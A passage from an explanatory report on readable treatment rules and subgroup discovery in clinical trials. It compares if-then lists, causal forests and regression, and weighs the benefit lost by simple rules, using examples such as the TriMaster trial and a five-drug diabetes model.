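The algorithm can miss a subgroup even when an acceptable list could describe it. Suppose that A is better for patients with low or high values of a blood test, and B is better for a narrow band in the middle. The list "A if below 100; otherwise A if above 150; otherwise B" would be correct. It uses separate lines for the two cut-offs because the ten forms do not allow two cut-offs for one feature in the same line. But with any single cut-off, most of the patients given B would do better on A. Giving everyone A therefore looks best at the first step, and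 the algorithm stops before adding a line. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, give a mathematical example of this failure and avoid it by starting from a flexible model.

### Summarising a flexible model

A causal forest is a flexible model that averages the results of thousands of decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) points out that clinicians cannot easily use such an average to describe which patients benefit from treatment.

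Researchers can instead derive a readable rule from the model's estimates. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One is to fit a small tree and read the subgroup from its branches. The other is to list the groups defined by one or two cut-offs and choose among them by size and estimated effect. Either way, researchers use the flexible model's predictions only to find the group, and the reported effect comes from the trial's standard analysis of the patients in it.

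A summary that describes a model well can still be a poor guide to treatment. Suppose a model estimates that drug A beats drug B by 40 points in patients under 40 and by 10 points in those aged 40 to 69, but loses by 5 points in those aged 70 or over. The three groups are the same size, and the summary may use only one cut-off. A tree that reproduces the estimates as closely as possible will split the patients at 40, where the effects differ most. The average effect is then positive on both sides, so everyone gets A, including the oldest patients. A cut-off at 70 reproduces the estimates less closely but gives each group the drug with the better estimated effect.

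The 2016 method avoids this problem because it counts only the loss in outcomes. Let Q̂(x, a) be the outcome that the flexible model predicts for a patient with characteristics x on treatment a, and let d_Q(x) be the treatment with the best prediction. Suppose the list gives treatment a to all patients in a group R. Compared with letting the model choose for them, this costs

(1/n) × Σ [Q̂(xᵢ, d_Q(xᵢ)) − Q̂(xᵢ, a)], summed over the patients in R,

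where n is the total number of patients. Zhang and colleagues call this "the price paid for interpretability". If a line covers 30 of 100 patients, the model would have chosen the same drug for 24 of them, and the other six lose 5 points each, the price is 30/100, or 0.3 points per patient.

A line that covers only a handful of patients, all with the same drug recommended by the model, can match the model's predicted outcomes exactly, so the smallest loss in predicted outcome would be a bad criterion on its own. The method therefore also favors lines that cover more patients and use fewer features. It evaluates each line as if everyone not yet covered will get the model's choice. This lets it find the middle band in the blood test example, because it can select "A if below 100" first while patients above 100 still get the model's choice.

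Zhang and colleagues designed the method for successive decisions, such as which drug to start and what to do if it fails. The algorithm finds a list for the last decision, then works backwards, judging each earlier choice on the assumption that doctors will follow the later lists. At every stage, the estimated loss in patient outcomes from using a readable list depends on the model's predictions. If the model has fitted noise, a line in the list that ignores the noise will appear to worsen outcomes even when it doesn't.

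Mellem, Kollada and colleagues (2021) give an example of a summary in *Explainable AI enables clinical trial patient selection to retrospectively improve treatment effects*. They used data on 197 patients with schizophrenia from a trial of the antipsychotic paliperidone against placebo. A regression used age, sex, 30 symptom ratings and a few other scales to predict each patient's symptom score after six weeks on the drug and after six weeks on placebo. They used the difference between the two predictions as an index of how much the patient stood to gain from the drug, and labelled the 100 patients with a predicted gain of at least 9.5 points as suited to it. They chose this threshold to split the sample roughly in half, which helps the next algorithm, rather than for any special clinical meaning.

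That algorithm, the same kind that produced Letham and colleagues' stroke list, learned an if-then list that reproduces the labels. Five runs on different parts of the data produced lists that differed in wording, but most picked out patients who scored at least 3 out of 7 for uncooperativeness or for disturbance of volition (difficulty starting and controlling one's actions).

For patients left out of the training data, the lists agreed with the index labels 74.1% of the time. The drug's advantage over placebo was 0.82 standard deviations in the full sample, 1.51 in the group the index chose and 1.24 in the group the lists chose. The lists therefore kept about 60% of the index's apparent improvement over the full sample. These figures are probably too high, because the index had used the outcomes of all 197 patients, including those Mellem and colleagues later used to test the lists. They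 did not test the final list on another trial.

How much the disagreement matters depends on how doctors use the list. If they follow the list, they can read the rule they are following, and its disagreement with the index matters only if patients do worse. If they follow the index and use the list to explain it, the explanation will be wrong for about one patient in four. The list also doesn't show who should go without paliperidone, because the drug beat placebo in the sample as a whole, and a patient with a predicted gain of 9 points fell outside the group labelled as suited to it.

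### Searching for the patients who benefit most

Some searches look for one subgroup with an unusually large treatment effect instead of a rule for everyone. Two methods for this, both published in 2011, are still common points of comparison. Virtual Twins predicts how each patient would do on each treatment, as if the patient had an identical twin taking the other one, and then fits a tree to the differences between the two predictions. SIDES divides patients by one feature at a time and then divides the promising groups again, without predicting individual outcomes.

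A search for the largest effect tends to select a very small group. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *CAPITAL*, argue that this harms the patients who are wrongly left out, and that it can also prevent a drug from being approved or make it unprofitable to sell. Their algorithm looks for the largest subgroup whose average effect meets a required minimum. It ranks patients by estimated effect and works down the ranking while the average stays above that minimum. It then tries every small decision tree and keeps the one that best separates the patients above the stopping point from those below it. In one simulation with 1,000 patients, the largest subgroup that met the requirement contained 65% of them. CAPITAL selected 65% on average, and a version of Virtual Twins selected 35%.

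But a subgroup that benefits on average can include patients whom the treatment harms. In the same simulation, 22% of the patients whom CAPITAL selected were better off without the treatment. CAPITAL could include them because large benefits to others kept the average up. Cai and colleagues also tested a penalty for including such patients. The heaviest penalty reduced their share of the subgroup to 6% and shrank the subgroup to 52% of all patients. A doctor who has to justify a prescription to one patient would want that penalty, because an average benefit to the subgroup doesn't justify treating a patient whose own characteristics show that the treatment will harm her.

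*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) lets the user choose how much weight to give subgroup size relative to treatment effect. The algorithm takes effect estimates from any model and searches for a rule set. It scores each candidate by s^α × e, where s is the share of people covered, e is their average estimated effect on a standard scale, and α is the weight given to size. Suppose one subgroup covers 20% of patients and gains 10 points, while another covers 80% and gains 5. With α at 0, the small subgroup scores higher, 10 to 5. With α at 1, the large one scores higher, 4 to 2, and at 0.5 they tie. Running the search with different weights produces a range of subgroups, from small ones with large effects to large ones with smaller effects.

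Limiting the number of conditions, both in each rule and in total, keeps the result readable. Chiu prefers rule sets to trees because every path through a tree begins with the same question. For example, the rule set "under 60 AND normal kidney function AND BMI above 30, OR under 60 AND normal kidney function AND high blood pressure" has only two rules, but a tree needs four levels to express it. Allowing four levels also allows trees with 16 leaves.

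In a simulation with 10,000 people, 58 of the 69 combinations of features that the algorithm found were real, and 161 of its 170 conditions pointed in the right direction. Chiu also tested the algorithm on real but non-medical data from 7,830 participants in a randomised study of Job Corps, an American job training programme. Effects were similar in the 30% of people held back for testing, but Chiu had estimated everyone's effects before setting these people aside, so the test was not fully independent. The smallest subgroups had at most twice the average effect, which was not enough to make up for the statistical power lost by having so few people. Chiu acknowledges that instability is a key problem for rule-based methods.

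How researchers choose among the candidates can matter more than which algorithm proposes them. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, compared three algorithms, all limited to subgroups with at most two cut-offs and a minimum size. In simulated trials, they planted a subgroup of patients whom the treatment harmed and tried several ways of choosing:

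| Candidate chosen | Harmed patients found | Other patients correctly left out |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 24–36% | Over 90% |
| Largest | 84–90% | 36–47% |

The largest candidate was about three times the size of the planted subgroup, so it included most of the harmed patients because it included most of the trial. León and Anderson prefer a compromise, the largest candidate whose effect is within 20% of the strongest. This candidate was closest to the true size, at 12–19% too large, and still excluded over 90% of the patients outside the planted subgroup. The pattern was the same for all three algorithms.

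In causal rule learning, Wu and colleagues add up the weighted effects of all the subgroups a patient belongs to. The method starts by collecting thousands of candidate subgroups from the trees of a causal forest. A regression then gives each subgroup a weight and sets most of the weights to zero. To get a shorter list worth reading, the researchers then drop any remaining subgroup whose rule fails to separate patients with different estimated effects, or separates them better without one of its conditions.

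In 54 simulated settings, the method's effect estimates were nearly always among the most accurate, although the simulated effects followed the method's assumptions. The method chose treatments no better than a causal forest or even a single tree, because all three usually got the sign of the effect right.

Wu and colleagues also analysed the records of 2,850 patients with a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. They compared closing the hole through a catheter with minimally invasive surgery, and counted the days each patient spent out of hospital in the following year. The method was about as accurate as its rivals, but its formula is hard to defend. Within each of the eight most influential subgroups, the catheter's advantage was only 3 to 8 days. Yet the formula's weights added 349 days to a patient's estimated benefit for belonging to one subgroup and subtracted 323 for belonging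 to another, defined only as patients older than 5 and no older than 9. A cardiologist could understand every condition and still be unable to explain to a parent why a child's age should make so large a difference. The subgroup that adds 349 days also depends on the type of operating room, which the doctor may not know when choosing the procedure.

All these methods use estimated treatment effects to guide the search. In *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects Without Causal Heuristics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this is unnecessary if patients fall into distinct groups within which everyone has the same expected outcome on a given treatment. Any other subgroup is a mixture of these groups, and the average effect in a mixture cannot exceed the largest effect among its parts. The subgroup with the largest effect must therefore be one of the original groups. To find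 these groups, Yang and colleagues grow an ordinary decision tree that predicts outcomes from patients' features and treatment. They then estimate the effect in each leaf from patients not used to grow the tree, and pick the leaf with the largest effect.

The test used 77 datasets that combined real records with simulated outcomes, so the true effects were known. The average true effect in the chosen subgroup was 10.54, compared with 7.84 for the next best method and 4.62 for SIDES. The ordinary tree came first in 51.9% of the datasets, even though the simulated outcomes did not follow the assumption about distinct groups.

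The approach works less well under a strict limit on length. A tree that predicts outcomes splits on prognostic features as well as predictive ones. In the invented trial, it would split on smoking first, because smoking changes the response rate by 20 points and age changes it by only 10 when the results for both drugs are pooled. A large tree would still split on age later. But in a tree limited to two or three levels, a few strong prognostic features could use up all the splits, leaving none for a feature that matters for the choice of drug.

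### Limits on what a rule may contain

A rule can have an acceptable form and still be unusable in a clinic. Clinicians therefore also limit the content of rules, and each limit excludes some real subgroups.

| Limit | Reason | A true subgroup that the search would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customary cut-offs | Doctors already know them | Patients with a BMI of 27–30, if the better drug changes at 27 and the custom is 30 |
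| Routinely measured features | Doctors have the results when they prescribe | Carriers of a gene variant that no routine test detects |
| Minimum size | Estimates from few patients are unreliable | The 1% of patients who benefit enormously |
| Plausible direction of effect | Many surprising findings are due to chance | Patients who respond through an undiscovered mechanism |
| Barred features | Law, fairness or patients' trust | Patients who share a barred characteristic and respond differently |

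Using a customary cut-off often makes little difference to patients' outcomes. If the effect changes gradually with BMI and crosses zero at 27, a cut-off of 30 assigns the less effective drug only to patients between 27 and 30, who do almost equally well on either drug. The loss is larger when the effect changes abruptly. Researchers supply the candidate cut-offs for the 2015 list algorithm and may take them from guidelines or from the data.

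Clinicians want subgroups of a minimum size, defined by routine measurements, because a search without these limits can return rules that are hard to evaluate or apply. *Discovering Subgroups with Exceptional Survival Characteristics* (2026), which looks for unusual survival rather than treatment effects, includes a rule that combines ranges for seven genes and covers 12 patients. If six of those patients had taken one drug and six had taken another, a single patient's outcome would change a drug's response rate by 17 percentage points. A doctor would also need seven gene measurements to apply the rule.

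Plausibility is a more contentious requirement. According to León and Anderson, the European Medicines Agency accepts a subgroup finding only if it is credible, which depends on whether there was reason to expect it and whether it has been replicated. Nobody had previously described uncooperativeness and disturbed volition as signs that a patient would respond to paliperidone, so a search limited to expected effects would have discarded the main finding of the schizophrenia study. That finding may be a coincidence, and only another trial could show whether it is. Researchers can let the search return surprising subgroups and then demand more evidence for them.

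Chiu cites economists who limit the set of acceptable rules to reflect ethical, legal and budget constraints as well as interpretability. Excluding a feature can hide differences in how well treatments work. Dennis and colleagues let ethnicity affect predicted HbA1c but not the comparison between drugs, so their model cannot detect a drug that works better in one ethnic group. A search that may use postcode but not ethnicity could also return a rule based on postcode, which would be harder to justify to a patient.

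The form of the rule also excludes subgroups, especially those that depend on many small influences. Suppose ten features are each present in half of all patients, independently of the others. Each feature shifts the comparison 4 points towards drug A if present and 4 points towards drug B if absent. The best rule gives A to patients with more than five of the features and B to everyone else, which raises the value by about 4.9 points compared with giving everyone the same drug. A list with one condition, whether on one feature or on two joined by AND or OR, raises it by at most 2 points. In a trial with 2,000 patients and response rates near 50%, the stopping test in the 2015 algorithm would require an estimated gain of about 2.6 points for the first line. Because the true gain is smaller than that, whether the search returned any subgroup would depend largely on chance.

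Yet the best rule in this example is easy to read. A doctor could count how many of the ten features a patient has and check whether the total exceeds five, much as doctors already add up points for CHA2DS2-VASc. The search would miss this rule only because the researchers allowed if-then lists but not point scores.

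## How much benefit is lost by keeping a rule readable

In the ten-feature example, no if-then list with a single condition could match the best rule, however many patients took part in the trial. With too few patients, a search may also choose the wrong feature or cut-off even though a better rule of the same kind exists. Requiring a readable rule increases the loss from rules that are too simple, but usually reduces the loss from having too little data.

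### Restriction loss and estimation loss

Let d* be the best possible rule given patients' recorded characteristics, d_Π the best rule of an acceptable kind, and d̂ the rule that the search returns. If V is a rule's true value, the total shortfall is

V(d*) − V(d̂) = [V(d*) − V(d_Π)] + [V(d_Π) − V(d̂)].

The first bracket is the restriction loss, the benefit that no acceptable rule can achieve. *Treatment Effect Estimation for Optimal Decision-Making* (2025) points out that this loss is zero if the acceptable rules include one that gives every patient the drug with the better conditional effect. Otherwise, collecting more data does not change it. The second bracket is the estimation loss, which arises because researchers must choose among the acceptable rules using data from a limited number of patients.

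The estimation loss tends to grow with the number of groups into which patients are divided. In a trial of 1,000 patients, half on each drug, with response rates near 50%, the estimated difference between the drugs has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points in each of two groups of 500, and 10 points in each of ten groups of 100. If one drug is truly better by 5 points in every group, the estimate will favour the wrong drug about 13% of the time in the large groups and 31% of the time in the small ones. These errors lower the average response rate by 0.7 and 1.5 points respectively. The finer division must therefore gain about 0.9 points from matching treatment to the ten groups to make up for its larger loss. With 20,000 patients, the estimate would favour the wrong drug in the ten groups only about 1% of the time.

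A readable rule can therefore do better than a flexible model in an ordinary trial and worse in a large database. But restricting the rule does not always reduce the estimation loss. A search that builds a list one line at a time can miss a good list, and flexible methods have their own protection against noise, such as penalties that shrink weak effects towards zero.

### If-then lists against regression

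Zhang and colleagues tested their 2015 list algorithm on simulated patients. For two treatments and a continuous outcome, they generated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients in each setting. They measured the value of the resulting rules in another million simulated patients. Because they chose the formulas that produce the outcomes, one can calculate the value of the best possible rule and of giving everyone the better single treatment.

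The table shows three of the settings. The main figures are for datasets with ten features, and those in brackets are for datasets with 50 features, most of them irrelevant. Higher values are better.

| Form of the true best rule | Same treatment for all | Best possible | If-then list | Linear regression | Flexible method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with two conditions | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.78 (2.76) | 2.53 (2.51) | 2.53 (2.36) |
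| Sum of two features | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.70 (2.70) | 2.80 (2.79) | 2.79 (2.73) |
| Sum of four features | 2.00 | 3.37 | 2.89 (2.89) | 3.37 (3.36) | 3.35 (3.27) |

When the true rule was a list, the list algorithm captured nearly all the available benefit. Linear regression did worse because a weighted sum cannot reproduce a rule of the form "B if one feature is low and another is high, otherwise A". The flexible method, a support vector regression, can approximate almost any rule, so its shortfall of 0.27 was nearly all estimation loss. The shortfall grew to 0.44 with 40 more features to mislead the search.

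When the true rule was a sum of four features, the list captured 0.89 of a possible gain of 1.37, or about 65%. The true rule was to give the second treatment if features one and three add up to more than features two and four, which a doctor could apply by hand. As in the ten-feature example, the loss came from requiring a list when a different readable form would have worked. A longer list could also have come closer, but the search stopped when further lines no longer passed its test.

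Lists also did better than linear regression in two settings where the true rule was neither a list nor a sum, by 2.59 to 2.54 and 3.98 to 3.46. The pattern was similar when the outcome was success or failure. With ten features, when the true rule was a list, treatment succeeded in 77% of patients using the list and 74% using regression. When the true rule was a sum of four features, the rates were 71% for the list and 76% for regression.

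The simulated effects were large compared with the random variation in outcomes. In the first row of the table, the second treatment was better by 2 units for some patients and worse by 1 for the others, while the random variation had a standard deviation of 1. Real differences between drugs are often much harder to detect. Shields and colleagues planned TriMaster to detect a difference of 3 mmol/mol, only 0.35 standard deviations. Estimation loss therefore probably matters more in real trials than in these simulations, and this favours simple rules.

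Zhang and colleagues also compared lists with regression in two real trials. They repeatedly fitted each rule to data from 80% of the patients and measured its value in the other 20%. In the breast cancer trial, estimated three-year disease-free survival was 65% under the list and 66% under a regression that used five features. The two rules assigned the same treatment to 86% of the 1,164 women, so the comparison depends on the other 160 or so, and a gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

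The gap was wider in chronic depression. Patients' average score on the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression, where lower is better, was 12.9 under the list with four features and 11.8 under the regression with 24. Zhang and colleagues regard the list as a high-quality rule, but the share of the benefit it loses depends on how patients would have done if all of them had received the combination of nefazodone and psychotherapy, which worked best in the trial as a whole. The list would have captured half of the regression's improvement if the average score on the combination were 14, but almost none if it were 13.

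### Fitting a simple rule to a flexible model's advice

Shen and colleagues try to reduce the estimation loss without changing the form of the rule. They fit a flexible model that adds up 200 small trees, then fit a single small tree or a linear formula to the treatments the model recommends. The restriction loss is unchanged, but the simple rule is based on smoothed predictions instead of noisy individual outcomes.

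In eight simulated scenarios with samples of 1,000 patients, simple rules made this way generally had higher values than rules of the same form fitted directly to the outcomes. The flexible model itself did best, so a readable rule will not necessarily outperform a flexible one in a trial-sized sample.

Shen and colleagues then studied who should have chemotherapy after surgery for stage II or III colon cancer, using Dutch registry records of 27,057 patients who had had the surgery. The flexible model used 15 features. The tree required at most two questions, about whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes and how far the tumour had grown. Estimated five-year survival was 69.5% under both rules, compared with 66.0% under the treatment patients actually received.

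This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shen and colleagues used the flexible model's own predictions to estimate the value of both rules. If the model is wrong about some group of patients, the tree will copy the error and the comparison will not reveal it. The estimated improvement over the treatments patients actually received also assumes no unmeasured confounding.

The two rules began to differ when the burden of chemotherapy was given more weight. When Shen and colleagues treated chemotherapy as 15% as bad as death, estimated survival was 67.6% under the tree and 65.5% under the flexible model. But their figures imply that the tree assigned chemotherapy to about 41% of patients and the flexible model to about 23%. After accounting for that burden, the flexible model did slightly better. With only two questions, the tree could not identify the patients whose benefit was large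 enough to justify the treatment.

### What the TriMaster cut-offs gain and lose

Both TriMaster rules use a single cut-off. The BMI rule assigns pioglitazone to patients with a BMI above 30 and sitagliptin to the rest. The kidney rule assigns canagliflozin to patients with normal kidney function and sitagliptin to those with mildly reduced function. The benefit of each rule depends on what it is compared with. The table shows the average reduction in HbA1c per patient, in mmol/mol, calculated from the effects in each group and the numbers of patients who ranked the drugs.

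| The rule compared with | BMI rule | Kidney rule |
|---|---|---|
| Giving each patient the opposite drug | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Giving everyone sitagliptin | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Giving everyone the rule's other drug | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The trial's headline figure of 2.9, which adds the two groups' gains together, is larger than any of these. Shields and colleagues round it to 3 and equate this to three years without needing another drug, because HbA1c typically rises by 1 mmol/mol a year. By the same reasoning, a gain of 1.5 corresponds to about 18 months. The BMI rule gains about seven months compared with giving everyone pioglitazone.

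The difference in effect between the two drugs changed steadily with BMI instead of jumping at 30. A cut-off discards information about how much each patient benefits, but it does not necessarily worsen the choice of drug. If BMI is the only feature and the better drug changes at exactly 30, the cut-off gives every patient the same drug as the full formula would.

The lost information matters when a doctor has to weigh the benefit against something else, such as a side effect. Suppose pioglitazone's advantage over sitagliptin is zero at a BMI of 30 and grows by 0.25 mmol/mol with each unit above that. A patient with a BMI of 31 would gain 0.25 mmol/mol and a patient with a BMI of 40 would gain 2.5, but the rule gives both the same advice. If they would accept pioglitazone's extra weight gain only for a benefit of at least 1 mmol/mol, the first should take sitagliptin and the second pioglitazone.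 The information also matters when a patient's features favour different drugs, because a strong effect of one feature can outweigh a weak effect of another. Shields and colleagues therefore expect models that combine several continuous features to eventually be more useful than their own cut-offs.

### A model with nine features

The five-drug model of Dennis and colleagues is of this kind. It represents a feature such as BMI with a smooth curve for each drug class, and each curve can bend several times. The nine predictive features contribute 33 terms per class, too many to calculate by hand. But Dennis and colleagues describe interactions only between features and drug classes, not between features. The predicted difference between two drugs is therefore a sum of nine separate contributions, which software could show to a doctor as a simple chart.

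In the matched comparison, HbA1c was 5.3 mmol/mol lower in patients who had started the top-ranked class. A second test, on the most recent two years of records, gave 5.0. Subtracting TriMaster's 1.5 from these figures would not give the cost of using a simple rule, because the two studies measured different things:

| | TriMaster's BMI rule | Five-drug model |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | The other of two drugs | Any of the other four classes |
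| Average difference between the drugs | Almost none | Substantial |
| Time of measurement | After 16 weeks | About a year after starting |
| Evidence | Each patient took both drugs in a randomised order | Matched pairs of patients in ordinary care |

The average difference between drugs matters most. The model ranked DPP-4 inhibitors, the class that includes sitagliptin, first in 12 of 212,166 drug starts, but they made up 39% of the starts used to build the model. Much of the benefit for a patient who avoids them may come from taking a drug that works better for most people, and choosing that drug requires no information about the patient. Patients in ordinary care also started with higher HbA1c than those in the trials, which leaves more room for the drugs' effects to differ.

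Dennis and colleagues also estimated that average HbA1c would have been 4.3 mmol/mol lower if every patient had started the drug class the model ranked first for them. Doctors had chosen that class only 15% of the time. The reduction is a gain over the doctors' actual choices, and a simple rule might have achieved a good part of it.

One candidate rule, based on the model's recommendations, would give women a GLP-1 receptor agonist and men a sulfonylurea. The model ranked GLP-1 receptor agonists first in 72% of drug starts among women but only 9% among men, for whom sulfonylureas ranked first most often (42%). The rule would therefore match the model's first choice in about 54% of all starts. Many of the other patients might lose little, because in 76% of starts at least one other class came within 3 mmol/mol of the best. The rule would ignore weight, low blood sugar and protection of the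 heart and kidneys, so it is not a sensible way to prescribe. But testing it on the same records would show how much of the glucose benefit depends on the eight features other than sex.

The closest comparison uses TriMaster's patients. Across all three pairs of drugs, patients' HbA1c was 1.9 mmol/mol lower on the drug the model recommended than on the alternative (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.4). The simple rules lowered HbA1c by 1.5 and 1.4 mmol/mol on two of those pairs. The model's advantage is therefore about 0.4 or 0.5 mmol/mol, although its confidence interval includes the simple rules' results. The comparison is also uneven, because the model's average includes canagliflozin against pioglitazone, for which the trial tested no simple rule. TriMaster was also among the studies used to choose the model's nine features.

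Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) found a larger gap in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, which compared a model based on simple clinical features with the diabetes subtypes. They developed both approaches in one trial and tested them in another, RECORD. Mori and colleagues report that choosing drugs by the model lowered HbA1c by an additional 3.9 mmol/mol, compared with 1.8 for choosing by subtype.

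This shows what can happen when researchers replace continuous measurements with a few categories, but it overstates the benefit lost by keeping a rule readable. The subtypes were not designed to choose between drugs, and a short rule built for that purpose might have done better. A small difference in one measurement can also change a patient's subtype. Mori and colleagues describe two women who are identical except that one has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5. They fall into different subtypes, but the five-drug model recommends the same drugs for both.

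No trial has yet shown whether patients do better when their doctors use the five-drug model. In July 2026, Mori and colleagues were still calling for a trial comparing healthcare providers who use the model with those who do not. The model's developers told Desang, a diabetes magazine, in 2025 that they hoped to bring it into the NHS and might run a trial and assess its cost-effectiveness.

The choice that the model was built for has changed. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for England, updated its advice on type 2 diabetes on 18 February 2026 (Diabetes on the Net, 2026). *NICE NG28 update* (Milne, 2026) reports that the standard treatment from diagnosis is now metformin with an SGLT2 inhibitor, the class that includes canagliflozin, unless the patient cannot take them. In the model's data, SGLT2 inhibitors were one of five options for patients who had already tried another drug.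 Doctors can remove a drug that a patient already takes from the model's list, but the model's benefit among the remaining classes may differ from 5 mmol/mol. The change also affects TriMaster's kidney rule, because many patients will already be taking one of the two drugs it chooses between.

The model also omits the newest drugs, because too few patients in the records had started semaglutide, and tirzepatide was not yet in use in the UK. Dennis and colleagues expect the model will need recalibrating before it can include tirzepatide or injected semaglutide, which lower glucose more than the older drugs.

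### Whether a good simple model usually exists

Cynthia Rudin argues that the search for a readable model will often succeed without any loss of accuracy. Many different models often predict the same data almost equally well, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) starts from this observation. If there are enough of these models, some are likely to be simple.

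The argument also depends on the assumption that every complex model has a simple one close to it. For example, a small tree can often approximate a large one. If good models fill a large part of the space of possible models, and simple models are spread throughout it, some simple models will be good.

Noise helps explain why there are so many good models. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, a model's measured error varies more from sample to sample, and complex models more easily fit patterns that will not recur. Analysts who notice this switch to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about as well as the best. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect to find many good models in healthcare.

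In their main example, seven methods used 23 features of people's credit history to predict who would default on a loan. The methods were right between 69.7% and 73.8% of the time, and one of the more interpretable models did best. A single decision tree with seven leaves was right about 72% of the time. The organisers of the competition that supplied the data had thought no model could be both interpretable and accurate.

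*Prediction of Six-Month Glycemic Status in Type 2 Diabetes* also found that a model with many features was no better than the patient's current HbA1c alone at distinguishing who would reach a glucose target. But like the loan example, this involves predicting outcomes, not choosing between treatments.

Models that predict outcomes equally well can lead to treatment rules that differ greatly in benefit. In the invented trial, one model might predict a response for non-smokers and no response for smokers. Another might use only age and drug, predicting that younger patients respond to either drug and older patients only to B. Both would be right for 60% of patients. Because the first model ignores the drug, it cannot improve on the 55% response rate from giving everyone A. The second leads to the age rule, which raises the response rate to 65%. A researcher who chose the first model because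 it was simpler and equally accurate would lose that entire gain.

For treatment rules, the argument has to be tested on the rules' value rather than their predictive accuracy, and the evidence on value is mixed. The breast cancer list did about as well as regression, while the depression list did worse. The list algorithm failed in a simulation where the best treatment depended on the sum of four features, although the true rule was simple. Rudin and colleagues count point scores and sums of separate curves as interpretable models, so a failure of lists alone does not refute their argument. Choosing a drug is also easier in one respect than predicting an outcome, because a rule only has to get the sign of the treatment effect right.

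A trial may be too noisy to show how much benefit a readable rule loses. In a randomised trial of 2,000 patients, only about 1,000 happen to receive the drug that a given rule assigns, so the rule's estimated response rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Two rules whose true response rates differ by 2 points may therefore look equally good. Researchers who then choose the readable one may lower the true response rate by 2 points without detecting the loss.

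Rules with the same value can also give the same patient different drugs. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that competing estimates of treatment effects can disagree about particular subgroups. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes how someone refused a loan by one model may learn that an equally accurate model would have approved it, a problem other researchers have called a "crisis of justifiability". A patient could object to a prescription on the same grounds. Rules disagree most near the boundary between two decisions, where the drugs may be almost equally good, so a wrong choice may do the patient little harm. A doctor would still find it hard to explain why one rule should be chosen over another.

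Rudin and colleagues see the abundance of good models as an opportunity. Algorithms can now list every small decision tree whose performance is close to the best. One such search found 1,365 trees for a dataset on criminal reoffending. With a similar list of treatment rules, clinicians could discard those that conflict with medical knowledge or require an unavailable test, and choose another readable rule instead of resorting to a flexible model.

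### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent head-to-head tests don't show a consistent advantage for either interpretable or less interpretable methods. *Splitting the Difference* (2026) tested an interpretable version of the causal forest against three other tree-based methods on four datasets with known treatment effects. The interpretable version ranked first in two of eight comparisons, second in three and third in three. The rankings are based on errors in estimated effects, so they don't show which method would choose treatments best.

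*Locally Interpretable Individualized Treatment Rules for Black-Box Decision Models* (2026) measured how often methods chose the right treatment for simulated patients. Its interpretable method was right more than 99% of the time, almost the same as the flexible model it was based on, while a causal forest was right 97–99% of the time. But the method explains each patient's treatment separately instead of giving one short rule for everyone, so a doctor could explain one patient's treatment without being able to predict the next patient's. Accuracy this high suggests that the simulated choices were much easier than those in real trials.

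The simplest rule, giving every patient the same treatment, sometimes does well. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) used patient records to estimate how often different rules would achieve the desired outcome. A rule based on ridge regression, a kind of linear formula, achieved it in 45.8% of patients, compared with 40.9% for one based on XGBoost, which combines many trees, and 22.1% under current care. Treating everyone the same way did about as well as either model. Comparing the models only with current care would therefore have overstated the benefit of tailoring treatment to the patient.

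A study of how much benefit a readable rule loses should therefore compare the rule with both the same treatment for everyone and the best available flexible method. With only one of these comparisons, readers cannot tell whether a rule that loses 1 point gives up a tenth of the available benefit or all of it. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025), a marketing study, for example, measures the profit from sending everyone a promotion, then judges readable rules against the most profitable of several flexible methods.

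### Tests, drugs and paperwork

A rule's value usually doesn't account for the measurements needed to apply it. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations with ten features, a doctor following the list for the two-condition setting would need to measure an average of 1.64 features per patient, compared with 9.0 for the regression. With 50 features available, the figures were 1.80 and 21.3. The list reduces testing only if the tests are not already routine. In the depression trial, a patient who met the list's first condition needed only two of the four scores, but a clinic that gives everyone the full questionnaires would save nothing.

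The five-drug model uses mostly routine information, and one of its developers told Desang that clinics could adopt it at no extra cost. Diabetes on the Net notes that GPs would have to add a liver test, alanine aminotransferase, to the usual blood tests for diabetes reviews. It also warns that the model often recommends GLP-1 receptor agonists where guidelines such as NICE's may not, so doctors would have to document their reasons carefully. Doctors following a rule already in a guideline would avoid most of that work.

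The cost of the drugs may matter more than the cost of the tests. The model ranked a GLP-1 receptor agonist or an SGLT2 inhibitor first in 62% of drug starts, and Mori and colleagues warn that following it could raise healthcare spending. But the model's predictions also show when a cheaper drug should work almost as well. The rule "GLP-1 receptor agonist for women" gives the same recommendation for a woman who would gain 8 mmol/mol and one who would gain 0.5, so a health service with a limited budget could not use it to decide whom to treat first. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), a study of hepatitis C treatment in people who also have HIV, assesses the cost-effectiveness of the treatment choices made by a small tree.

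Flexible models can also take more work to maintain. Dennis and colleagues had to adjust their model's average predictions in all three trials, because patients there did better on every drug than it had predicted. The model's estimates of how patients' features affect the choice of drug stayed the same. But they recommend checking the average effectiveness of each drug class before using the model in a new population, because an error in these averages could change how the drugs rank. A short rule needs the same check, but a clinic could correct it by changing one number. For example, if a drug works unusually well in one population, the best BMI cut-off could shift from 30 to 27 or 33.

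## What a prescriber needs to know about how a subgroup was found

A clinic can correct a badly placed cut-off in a short rule, but changing the cut-off will not help if the subgroup arose by chance. Chance subgroups are as easy to read as real ones, so to judge whether a subgroup is real, readers need to know how many others the search could have returned.

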